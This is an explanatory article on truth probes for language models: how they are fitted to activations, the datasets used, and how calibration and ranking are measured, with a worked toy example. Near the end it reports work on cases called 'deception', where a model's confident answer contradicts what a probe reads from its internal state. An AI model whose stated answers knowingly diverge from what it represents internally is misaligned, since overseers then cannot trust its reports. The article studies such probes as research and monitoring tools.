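# Checking truth probes on language models: predicted against actual truth, and what a flat plot means

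## What is a truth probe, and what does its output mean?

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its only input is a language model's internal state, meaning the numbers the model computes while it processes the statement. Its output is a single number, normally between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Researchers use truth probes to study whether language models represent truth internally, and some propose using them to flag false output before a reader sees it.

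The first papers on truth probes date from 2022 and 2023. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) showed that a probe could answer yes-no questions from a model's internal state without any labelled examples. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trained a small neural network on labelled true and false statements. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) then argued that a weighted sum of the values in the internal state is enough to tell true from false for simple factual statements. The models in these papers are far behind current ones, but the methods have hardly changed. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) and *LUMOS* (2026) both still use Azaria and Mitchell's method.

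### Why not just ask the model?

The standard argument, from Burns and colleagues, is that a model's output can drift from the truth for reasons that have little to do with the information the model holds. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters can't catch. They tested this by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This demonstration rests on one model, because the misleading prefix had little effect on most of the others.

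Azaria and Mitchell pointed to a more ordinary reason that a model's output can differ from its internal state. A model writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, although it is one of the two largest.

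They also compared probing with asking the model directly. Given a few labelled examples and then a statement to judge, OPT-6.7b was right about 54% of the time on average, against 71% for their best probe on the same model. The gap reflects OPT-6.7b's weakness at judging statements at least as much as the strength of probing. When they asked GPT-4 to judge 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written, it was right on 84.4% of them, while no probe on OPT's internal state got much past 71%, even with a tuned cut-off. Asking a better model is therefore a better way to find out whether a sentence is true, but probes are useful where a model's words and its internal state might disagree.

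Azaria and Mitchell guessed that a model trained to predict text might represent truth because this helps with prediction. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is more likely to go on to say that this is an old misconception. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer toy model in which something like this happens. Its training data put true statements next to other true statements, and false ones next to other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which lowered its prediction error. The paper presents this as one possible way for a model to come to represent truth, and reports some supporting experiments on real pretrained models.

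### From a sentence to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It assigns each token a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, or hidden state. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its main model, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 components. If "The city of Paris is in France." splits into eight tokens, the model computes 256 activations for it, or about a million numbers, and a typical probe uses just one of those activations.

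Most researchers take the activation over the last token, here the closing full stop, because it can draw on the whole statement. Information in these models flows only forwards, so the activation over "Paris" can't depend on "France", which comes later in the sentence, and therefore can't encode whether the statement is true.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model's activations actually hold a verdict on a statement's truth. They used a patching experiment, in which one copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two statements already marked TRUE or FALSE, then the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with the mark left for the model to fill in. They also ran the same text with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored the activations. They then swapped these into the Chicago run one at a time and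 measured how far each swap moved the model from FALSE towards TRUE. As one would expect, swaps over the city name had a large effect. So did swaps at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Swaps over the last word of the statement and its full stop also had an effect, and Marks and Tegmark concluded that the model probably stores a summary of the statement there, including its truth. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they saw this pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

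Using the full stop also avoids a practical problem with the last word. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

No theory predicts which layer will work best, so the choice is made by experiment. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers and found that the 20th of 32 worked best for OPT-6.7b and the 16th worked best for LLaMA-2-7b. *LUMOS* trains a probe at each layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on statements set aside for that purpose. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

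### Fitting the probe

Poulis and colleagues give a clean version of the recipe. They start with 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and run each through the model. They keep the activation over the final token at one layer, train on 1,116 of the statements and hold out the other 478 for testing. They then subtract the average training activation from every activation ("centring"), so that only differences between statements remain. What they fit is a logistic regression, whose general form is

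$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the centred activation of a statement, $w$ is a vector of weights, and $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum of the components of $h$. The offset $b$ is a constant, which Poulis and colleagues fix at zero. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. The predicted truth is the resulting value, $p$. The actual truth is the label $y$, which is 1 if the makers of the dataset marked the statement true and 0 if they marked it false.

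Fitting the probe means adjusting $w$ to minimise the average of $-[y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$ over the training statements. This loss becomes very large when the probe assigns a very high probability to the wrong answer. The direction of $w$ is the truth direction. Moving an activation along it raises the predicted truth, while moving at right angles to it leaves the prediction unchanged.

This toy example uses four invented raw activations, each with two components. Their average is (3, 2), and fitting the probe with a penalty on large weights gives roughly $w = (1, 0.4)$ and $b = 0$.

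| Statement | Label | Raw activation | Centred | Score $w \cdot h$ | Predicted truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | (5, 2) | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Sevastopol is in Ukraine | 1 | (4, 4) | (1, 2) | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Baghdad is in China | 0 | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| Denver is in Vietnam | 0 | (2, −1) | (−1, −3) | −2.2 | 0.10 |

A held-out statement, "Toronto is in Canada", has raw activation (3.5, 1.8). Centring gives (0.5, −0.2), so the score is 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42 and the predicted truth is 0.60.

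Suppose instead that the penalty had been weaker and the weights had come out twice as large, at (2, 0.8). The truth direction and the ranking of the statements are the same, but the Toronto statement now gets 0.70. For a given direction, the size of the weights determines how confident the probe looks. With no penalty, the weights in this example would grow without limit and push every training statement towards 0 or 1, because a straight line separates the two classes perfectly. The same happens with real models, because with 1,116 statements and 4,096 components, some choice of weights will almost always separate the training data, even if the labels are random. A good fit to the training statements is therefore very weak evidence that the probe works, and the probe has to be judged on held-out statements.

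Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler alternative, the mass-mean probe, which requires no fitting. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. In the toy case that is (1.5, 1) − (−1.5, −1) = (3, 2), and Toronto's predicted truth becomes 0.75. Burns and colleagues fit their contrast-consistent probe without labels, by searching for a direction along which the predicted truths of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

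Logistic and mass-mean probes classify about equally well on the larger LLaMA-2 models, but they find different directions. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish words and tested whether the model would then label the statements TRUE. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statements just like true ones, the mass-mean direction learned from city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic one scored 0.13. A probe can evidently classify statements well using a direction that the model itself uses little.

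### The standard datasets

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics: cities (1,458), companies (1,200), animals (1,008), chemical elements (930), inventions (876) and general scientific facts (612). They built the statements from tables for every topic except scientific facts. A table row gives a true statement, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and substituting a value from another row gives a false one, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and 48 were removed after two people checked them. To keep a probe from merely learning what true sentences about cities look like, they always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Accuracy on LLaMA-2-7b, at the best layer, ranged from 69% for elements to 92% for cities.

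Marks and Tegmark found some of these statements confusing and built their own sets, with sentences so simple that a model would almost certainly have the relevant fact. Their cities set uses one template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", and includes only cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognised countries. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise, sentences ending in a common country such as "China" would tend to be true, and a probe could do well from the country name alone. Companion sets insert "not" into the same sentences, join two of them with "and" or "or", or cover other subjects such as Spanish vocabulary and comparing numbers. Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on the negated ones.

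### Two things "true" can refer to

All of these datasets consist of statements given to the model, each labeled true or false. Other studies label whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let the model answer questions freely, compared each response with a reference answer, and labeled it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They then trained probes to predict these labels.

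The two targets behave differently, but they are easy to confuse because papers on both use the word "truthfulness". "The city of Paris is in France" has the same label for every model, whereas a correctness label belongs to one model's response, so a better model will get more 1s on the same questions. The best token to probe also differs. With Mistral-7b-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.71 from the last token of the response and 0.85 from the token that carries the answer ("Hartford", say, in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut). Asking the model whether its answer was right gave 0.66.

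Orgad and colleagues got 0.76 from the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, so there was not yet a statement to be true or false. They suggest that the activation there reflects the model's general ability to answer the question, which is different from the truth of a sentence.

### Reading the number

Taken literally, a predicted truth of 0.6 is the probe's estimate of the probability that the dataset's makers would have labelled the statement true, given its activation. Logistic regression gives some support for this reading, because if 60% of the statements with a certain activation are labelled true, the fitting loss is lowest when the probe outputs 0.6 for them. This support holds only for statements like the ones in training, and only if the fit went well. The procedure doesn't tie the number to the model's own degree of confidence, if it has one.

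Azaria and Mitchell reported the outputs of one of their probes for a few new sentences. "The Earth is flat" got 0.03 and "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" got 0.99, as one would hope. But "The world is round and rotates" got only 0.62, and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which they count as true, got 0.05, perhaps because the word is so rare. The score of 0.62 is unlikely to measure real doubt about whether the world is round.

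Their 245 model-written statements show the same problem on a larger scale. Slightly under half were true, yet the probes gave about 70% of them scores above 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell then used part of the set to find the best cut-off, which was between 0.81 and 0.91 depending on the layer. The new cut-off raised accuracy on the remaining statements, so most of those scoring between 0.5 and the new cut-off must have been false.

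## How is predicted truth compared with actual truth?

To check a truth probe, we compare the predicted truth $p_i$ of each held-out statement with its label $y_i$. A single statement is weak evidence. If a probe gives "Toronto is in Canada" a score of 0.6 and the statement is true, that doesn't show whether 0.6 was right, because about four in ten statements with that score should be false. It takes many statements to check whether higher scores go with true statements, and whether the share of true statements at each score matches the score. A probe can pass one check and fail the other. Most of the tools for distinguishing these two properties come from weather forecasting and medical statistics, where people have long judged probabilities against yes-or-no outcomes.

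Five invented probes make the tools easier to compare. Each probe scores the same 1,000 statements, 500 of them true, and gives at most two different scores.

| Probe | Lower score | Upper score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 statements at 0.1, 10% true | 500 at 0.9, 90% true |
| B | all 1,000 at 0.5, 50% true | – |
| C | 500 at 0.1, 50% true | 500 at 0.9, 50% true |
| D | 500 at 0.45, 10% true | 500 at 0.55, 90% true |
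| E | 500 at 0.1, 90% true | 500 at 0.9, 10% true |

A gets some statements wrong, but its scores match how often the statements given those scores are true. D sorts the statements exactly as A does, but its scores are closer to the middle of the scale. E has A's scores reversed.

### The raw scatter

The simplest plot has predicted truth on the horizontal axis, actual truth on the vertical axis and one dot per statement. Each statement is labelled either 0 or 1, so the dots form two horizontal strips, one at the top and one at the bottom. Even an excellent probe produces these strips, so a lack of dots along the diagonal doesn't mean the probe is bad.

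For probe A, the dots fall on four places: 450 at (0.1, 0), 50 at (0.1, 1), 50 at (0.9, 0) and 450 at (0.9, 1). The dots for C and E fall on the same four places in different numbers. Unless the plot marks how many dots lie on top of each other, the three probes look identical. Real probes spread their scores out more, but with a few thousand statements the strips of dots at 0 and 1 both fill up, and their densities are hard to compare by eye. Shifting the dots up or down at random by a small amount helps, as does drawing one histogram of scores for the true statements and another for the false ones. With either method, the reader still has to work out the share of true statements at each score in their head.

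### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots that share directly. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, set out the usual recipe. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, normally ten, and put each statement into the bin that contains its score. Then compute two averages for each bin $k$, which holds $n_k$ statements:

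$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} p_i, \qquad \bar y_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} y_i$$

Each bin of statements becomes a point, with the mean predicted truth $\bar p_k$ on the horizontal axis and the share of its statements that are true, $\bar y_k$, on the vertical axis. Some authors swap the axes. If the probe is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal.

A's two points, (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9), lie on the diagonal. C's points, (0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5), form a horizontal line. D's points, (0.45, 0.1) and (0.55, 0.9), form a line eight times as steep as the diagonal, and E's form a line that slopes down. B's only point, (0.5, 0.5), is on the diagonal, but a single point has no slope, so the plot can't show whether higher scores go with true statements.

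Zhu and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many statements each bin holds, and the point for a bin of only four statements can fall almost anywhere by chance. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, draw larger points for larger bins. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, replace the bins with a smooth curve and add a histogram of the scores.

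The choice of bins can change the diagram a lot. With ten bins, D's scores of 0.45 and 0.55 fall on either side of an edge at 0.5. With five bins, they both fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and the diagram has only one point, at (0.5, 0.5). D then looks exactly like B, although the probe is the same. If every score is different and every statement gets its own bin, the share of true statements in each bin is 0 or 1, and the diagram is the same as the raw scatter plot. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses ten bins with equal numbers of statements instead of equal widths. This avoids nearly empty bins, which helps with a probe that puts most of its scores close to 0 or 1, but a single bin may then cover a wide range of scores.

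Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, derive the bins from the data. Their method, CORP, assumes that the share of true statements never falls as the score rises, and finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the labels. This is called isotonic regression. A simple algorithm sorts the statements by score and lists their labels. Wherever a value is larger than the next one, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbouring blocks until the sequence no longer falls. For example, six statements with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 get the values 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Each level stretch of the curve acts as a bin.

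This is a clear improvement for a probe that mostly works, but the assumption behind it is risky when one doesn't yet know whether the probe works. For E, the share of true statements falls from 90% to 10%, so the algorithm merges everything and draws a level line at 0.5, the same line it draws for C. A CORP diagram therefore can't distinguish a reversed probe from an uninformative one, and anyone who gets a flat curve should also draw a plain binned diagram.

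In another variant, Zhu and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues plot the model's confidence in its chosen answer against how often that answer was right. For a truth probe, this folds the diagram in half, so that a score of 0.3 counts as 70% confidence that the statement is false. Folding can hide a bias. Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to 500 statements of which 60% are true, and 0.3 to another 500 of which 20% are true, so all of its scores are 0.1 too high. In the folded version, its confidence is 70% throughout, and it is right on 60% of the statements at 0.7 and 80% of those at 0.3. The average is 70%, so the probe appears perfectly calibrated.

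### Correlation and AUROC

The simplest number for whether scores and labels rise together is the ordinary correlation coefficient. When one of the two variables is a 0/1 label, it takes the form

$$r = \frac{\bar p_{\text{true}} - \bar p_{\text{false}}}{s_p}\,\sqrt{\bar y\,(1-\bar y)}$$

where $\bar p_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar p_{\text{false}}$ are the mean scores of the true and the false statements, $s_p$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and $\bar y$ is the base rate, meaning the share of all statements that are true. Probe A gives true statements 0.82 on average and false ones 0.18, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, so $r = (0.64/0.4) \times 0.5 = 0.8$. For D the difference between the means is only 0.08, but the standard deviation is 0.05, and $r$ is again 0.8. It is 0 for C and −0.8 for E. For B it is undefined, because the scores don't vary and the formula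 divides by zero.

A correlation with a 0/1 label is hard to judge by the usual standards. Even a perfectly calibrated probe whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a correlation of only about 0.58, because a statement with a score of 0.6 still has a label of 0 or 1. The correlation also changes if the scale of the scores is stretched unevenly, for instance by using the probe's raw weighted sum instead of the predicted truth.

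AUROC avoids this second problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. As a formula, with ties counting as half, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{true}} > p_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{true}} = p_{\text{false}})$$

With 500 true and 500 false statements, there are 250,000 pairs of one true and one false statement. Under probe A, the true statement scores higher in 450 × 450 = 202,500 of them, and the two tie in 45,000. Counting each tie as half gives (202,500 + 22,500)/250,000 = 0.9. D has the same order and the same ties, so it also gets 0.9. B gets 0.5 because every pair ties, and C gets 0.5 because its wins and losses cancel.

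The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) explains how to draw the curve. Each cut-off classifies every statement scored above it as true. The hit rate is the share of true statements classified as true, and the false alarm rate is the share of false statements classified as true. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. For A, any cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9 has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. The curve therefore runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.9) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.9.

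An AUROC below 0.5 means that reversing the scores would better separate true statements from false ones. E's AUROC of 0.1 is as far from chance as A's 0.9, and subtracting each of E's scores from 1 gives A's scores exactly.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average vertical distance between the reliability diagram and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size. For $N$ statements in all,

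$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_k - \bar p_k \rvert$$

Both of D's groups are 0.35 from the diagonal (0.45 against 0.10, and 0.55 against 0.90), so its ECE is 0.35. The ECE is 0 for A and B, 0.4 for C and 0.8 for E. By convention, an ECE below 0.05 counts as good calibration.

Because ECE is computed from the reliability diagram, it also depends on the choice of bins. D's ECE falls from 0.35 to 0 when ten bins are replaced with five. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote other statisticians, who complain in a review that the choice of bins is "fairly arbitrary" and lets an analyst "fudge results". The effect will rarely be as extreme in practice as it is for D, but a reported ECE is incomplete without its binning rule.

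The values for C and D are also close, even though D's scores predict truth well and C's don't predict it at all.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score covers ranking and calibration at once. It is the mean squared difference between score and label:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. For A, nine in ten statements are off by 0.1 and one in ten is off by 0.9, so the score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The score doesn't use bins.

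The squaring is there for a reason. Take a group of statements that all have the score $\bar p_k$ and of which a share $\bar y_k$ is true. Their mean squared error is

$$\bar y_k(1-\bar p_k)^2 + (1-\bar y_k)\,\bar p_k^2 = (\bar p_k - \bar y_k)^2 + \bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the score, and the first is smallest when the score equals the share of true statements. A probe therefore can't improve its expected result by giving scores more extreme or more moderate than that share. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The logistic loss used to fit the probe is also a proper scoring rule, but if a probe gives exactly 0 to a single true statement, its average loss is infinite. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of solar-flare forecasts, and one had an infinite average loss for this reason.

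In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. To get there from the formula above, average it over all groups and note that the average of $\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$ equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the variance of the groups' shares. The result is

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

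Reliability is the mean squared distance from the diagonal, so despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the mean squared distance from a horizontal line at the base rate, so it is high when the probe separates groups of statements that are mostly true from groups that are mostly false. Uncertainty depends only on the test set. It is 0.25 when half the statements are true, which is also the Brier score of a probe that gives every statement 0.5.

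Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to read the parts, as differences between Brier scores. Replacing each of D's scores with the actual share of true statements in its group turns D into A. Replacing each score with the overall base rate turns D into B. The reliability term is D's Brier score minus A's, or 0.2125 − 0.09 = 0.1225. The resolution term is B's minus A's, or 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

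Murphy's formula is exact only if all statements in a group have the same score. With five bins, D's reliability and resolution are both 0, and the three parts add up to 0.25, but D's actual Brier score is 0.2125. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that the parts belong to a coarser probe that gives every statement the mean score of its bin. With isotonic regression instead of bins, the parts do add up to the actual Brier score, but E's resolution comes out as 0 instead of 0.16, for the reason given above.

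A Brier score should also be reported with the base rate, the share of statements that are true. Probe A's 0.09 is a good result when half the statements are true. In a test set where 90% are true, a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.9 would also score 0.09.

### Calibrated and useless, miscalibrated and informative

| Probe | Correlation | AUROC | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
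|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| B | undefined | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.16 | 0.2125 |
| E | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

B is perfectly calibrated because it scores every statement 0.5 and half of them are true, but it is useless for telling true statements from false ones. D is badly calibrated but still informative, since calling its 0.55s true and its 0.45s false is right 90% of the time, the same as with A. Correlation and calibration are therefore separate requirements, and a probe has to meet both before we can read its output as a probability of truth.

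No single column shows this. ECE ranks B ahead of D, which is wrong for most purposes, and AUROC doesn't distinguish D from A. The Brier score gets the order of the five probes about right, but D's 0.2125 is so close to B's 0.25 that a reader could easily mistake D for a probe that has learned almost nothing. C scores worse than B because its confident predictions have no basis. E has the same resolution as A because resolution measures only how much the groups differ, not which one has the higher score.

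*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses what are in effect probes A and B to show how much calibration can miss. In its example, 90% of one kind of case and 10% of another turn out positive, and a predictor always outputs 0.5. The predictor's Brier score of 0.25 is split into 0.09 that can't be removed without knowing more about the cases than their kind, and 0.16 that comes from giving both kinds the same score. The 0.16 can't be calculated from the scores and labels alone, only by comparison with a better predictor. A probe like B would therefore have the same numbers in its row of the table whether its activations contained nothing about truth or it was discarding a great deal of what they contained.

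Results close to B occur in practice. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, scored true and false statements in eight languages by how much more probable each one was under a language model when the prompt described it as factual than when the prompt described it as not factual. This method uses the model's output probabilities rather than a probe, but the same measures apply. ECE was lower in Hindi than in English (0.060 against 0.158), but so was AUROC (0.58 against 0.78), and the Hindi Brier score was 0.248, almost exactly what a constant 0.5 would get. Srey and colleagues attribute the low ECE partly to scores bunched in a narrow range.

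### Calibration slope and intercept

ECE gives the size of the miscalibration but not its kind. The statistician David Cox proposed a more informative test in 1958. It converts each predicted truth to log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fits a logistic regression of the labels on the result:

$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

A calibrated probe has an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. A slope between 0 and 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Probe A has a slope of 1. D has a slope of about 11, because 0.55 has log-odds of only 0.2, while the observed 90% has log-odds of 2.2. C has a slope of 0 and E has a slope of −1. B's slope can't be estimated because its scores don't vary.

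The intercept is 0 for A, C, D and E because each has a mean score of 0.5 and treats high and low scores symmetrically. It changes with the base rate. Suppose A is tested on 100 true statements and 900 false ones, and still gives 0.9 to 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, and 0.1 to the rest. Then 90 true and 90 false statements score 0.9, so only half of the statements at that score are true. At 0.1, about 1% are true. The slope is still 1 and AUROC is still 0.9, but the intercept falls to −2.2, the log of the new odds of 1 to 9. Srey and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90%. ECE rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes, and correcting for the known base rate reduced it to as little as 0.04 without changing AUROC.

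Many papers report the slope without the intercept, which is a mistake. Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, found that 17 of 33 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 used the slope as their only measure of calibration. They took a formula for predicting differences in blood pressure and added 30 mm Hg to all its predictions. Every prediction was then too high, but the slope was still 1.015. Cox had called the slope a measure of "spread". In 12 validations of a model for deep-vein thrombosis, Stevens and Poppe found that the slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the medical equivalent of AUROC and almost none with whether predictions were right on average.

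The intercept and slope together can still miss calibration errors. calzone's *COX calibration analysis*, from the manual of a software package for such tests, gives the example of a model that is overconfident at high and low probabilities and underconfident in between. These errors can balance out to an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so one should also look at the diagram.

### Recalibration

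If a probe's scores are consistently too moderate or too extreme, recalibration can correct them without retraining the probe. It fits a function that maps each old score to a new one, using labelled statements that are in neither the training set nor the final test set.

Platt scaling uses Cox's regression as the function. Fit $a$ and $b$ on the calibration statements, and replace each $p$ with

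$$p' = \sigma\big(a + b\,\text{logit}(p)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. For D, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is about 11. A score of 0.55 has log-odds of 0.2, which become 2.2, and the new score is 0.9. By the same route, 0.45 becomes 0.1, so D has turned into A. Platt scaling would also repair the toy probe whose weights came out twice as large as they should have been. The fitted slope would be 0.5, and the Toronto statement would go back from 0.70 to 0.60.

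Isotonic regression, the method behind the CORP diagram, can also recalibrate scores by replacing each one with the height of the fitted curve at that score. It can correct a distortion of any shape as long as the order of the scores is right, whereas Platt scaling can only shift and stretch the log-odds. However, isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried both on truth probes for medical answers, fitting them on only about 100 statements. Platt scaling cut the mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression cut it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted.

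For C, Platt scaling fits a slope of 0 and isotonic regression fits a level line, because half the statements at 0.1 are true and so are half of those at 0.9. Both methods therefore move every statement to 0.5, which makes C the same as B. This removes the false confidence and lowers the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.25, but the new scores are just as useless for telling true statements from false ones. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that, in general, recalibration can remove the reliability term but can't recover information that the score has lost. AUROC also stays the same as long as the recalibration function never decreases, apart from the effect of any new ties.

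The two methods disagree only on E. An unrestricted Platt fit finds the slope of −1, flips the scores and produces A. Isotonic regression cannot flip them, so it produces B and loses a useful signal.

Calibration is much easier to repair than ranking, so it can be a mistake to choose between probes by their raw Brier scores. Among the solar-flare forecasts, Trinity College Dublin's had a Brier score of 0.193, worse than the Korean Space Weather Agency's 0.184. But miscalibration accounted for 0.034 of Dublin's score and only 0.007 of the Korean agency's. Isotonic recalibration on the same data would remove those losses, leaving about 0.159 for Dublin and 0.177 for the Korean agency, which shows that Dublin's forecasts contained more information about solar flares.

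## What does the plot look like when a probe works?

On the reliability diagram of a good probe, the points rise from the bottom left to the top right and stay close to the diagonal. Several published probes come near this when the test questions resemble the training questions. Most recent measurements cover probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. The evidence for probes that score given statements is older and more limited, and it begins with GPT-J, a model from 2021.

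### GPT-J in 2023

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of getting a probability out of the same model. The first, which they call querying, asks the model a question and compares the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers. The second runs the model on the question together with a candidate answer, then applies a linear probe to the last activation of the final layer. The label is 1 if the dataset counts the candidate answer as correct. The probe therefore estimates whether a supplied answer is correct, regardless of what the model would have answered.

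The experiments used GPT-J and the smaller GPT2-XL on three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-no questions that people typed into a search engine. SciQ contains science exam questions, each cut down to one right and one wrong answer. CREAK contains true and false claims written by crowdworkers.

In their plot for GPT-J, the probe's points lie near the diagonal. Querying was reasonably well calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. They gave no ECE, so one can only judge the distances by eye. They did give accuracies for GPT-J, in percent:

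| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ the probe was much better calibrated, meaning that its scores better predicted how often it would be wrong. But it was less than one point more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The 20-point gap on CREAK is less impressive than it looks, because querying did about as well there as random guessing would. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK. I expect much of that gap comes from the prompt.

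### When the probe and the answer disagree

Some earlier papers took such gaps as a sign that a model "knows" the truth and says something else. To check this, Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was. In one of their examples, the model wrongly answers yes to the question "Is Sting a police officer?"

Suppose the correct answer is "no", but the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, while the probe gives "no" 55%. The probe is right, but 55% is weak evidence that the activations contain a firm "no". Liu and colleagues call this confabulation, where the model's answer is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure.

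If the probe gave "no" a probability of 95% instead, they would call it deception, because the model's output and the probe are both confident and only the probe is right. They took the word from earlier papers and don't claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.

In the third kind, heterogeneity, the probe does better on one set of questions and querying does better on another. The probe does better overall if its set is larger.

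Deception was rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where querying was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had a substantial number of deception cases, and it also had many in which the probe was wrong instead. Most disagreements came from questions on which at least one of the two methods gave an uncertain answer.

The weighted averages in the table are evidence of heterogeneity. Liu and colleagues chose the weights on 500 separate examples. On SciQ, the average beat the probe by 1.9 points, which shouldn't happen if the probe were just a cleaner reading of whatever produces the model's answer. Each method must have used some information that the other missed.

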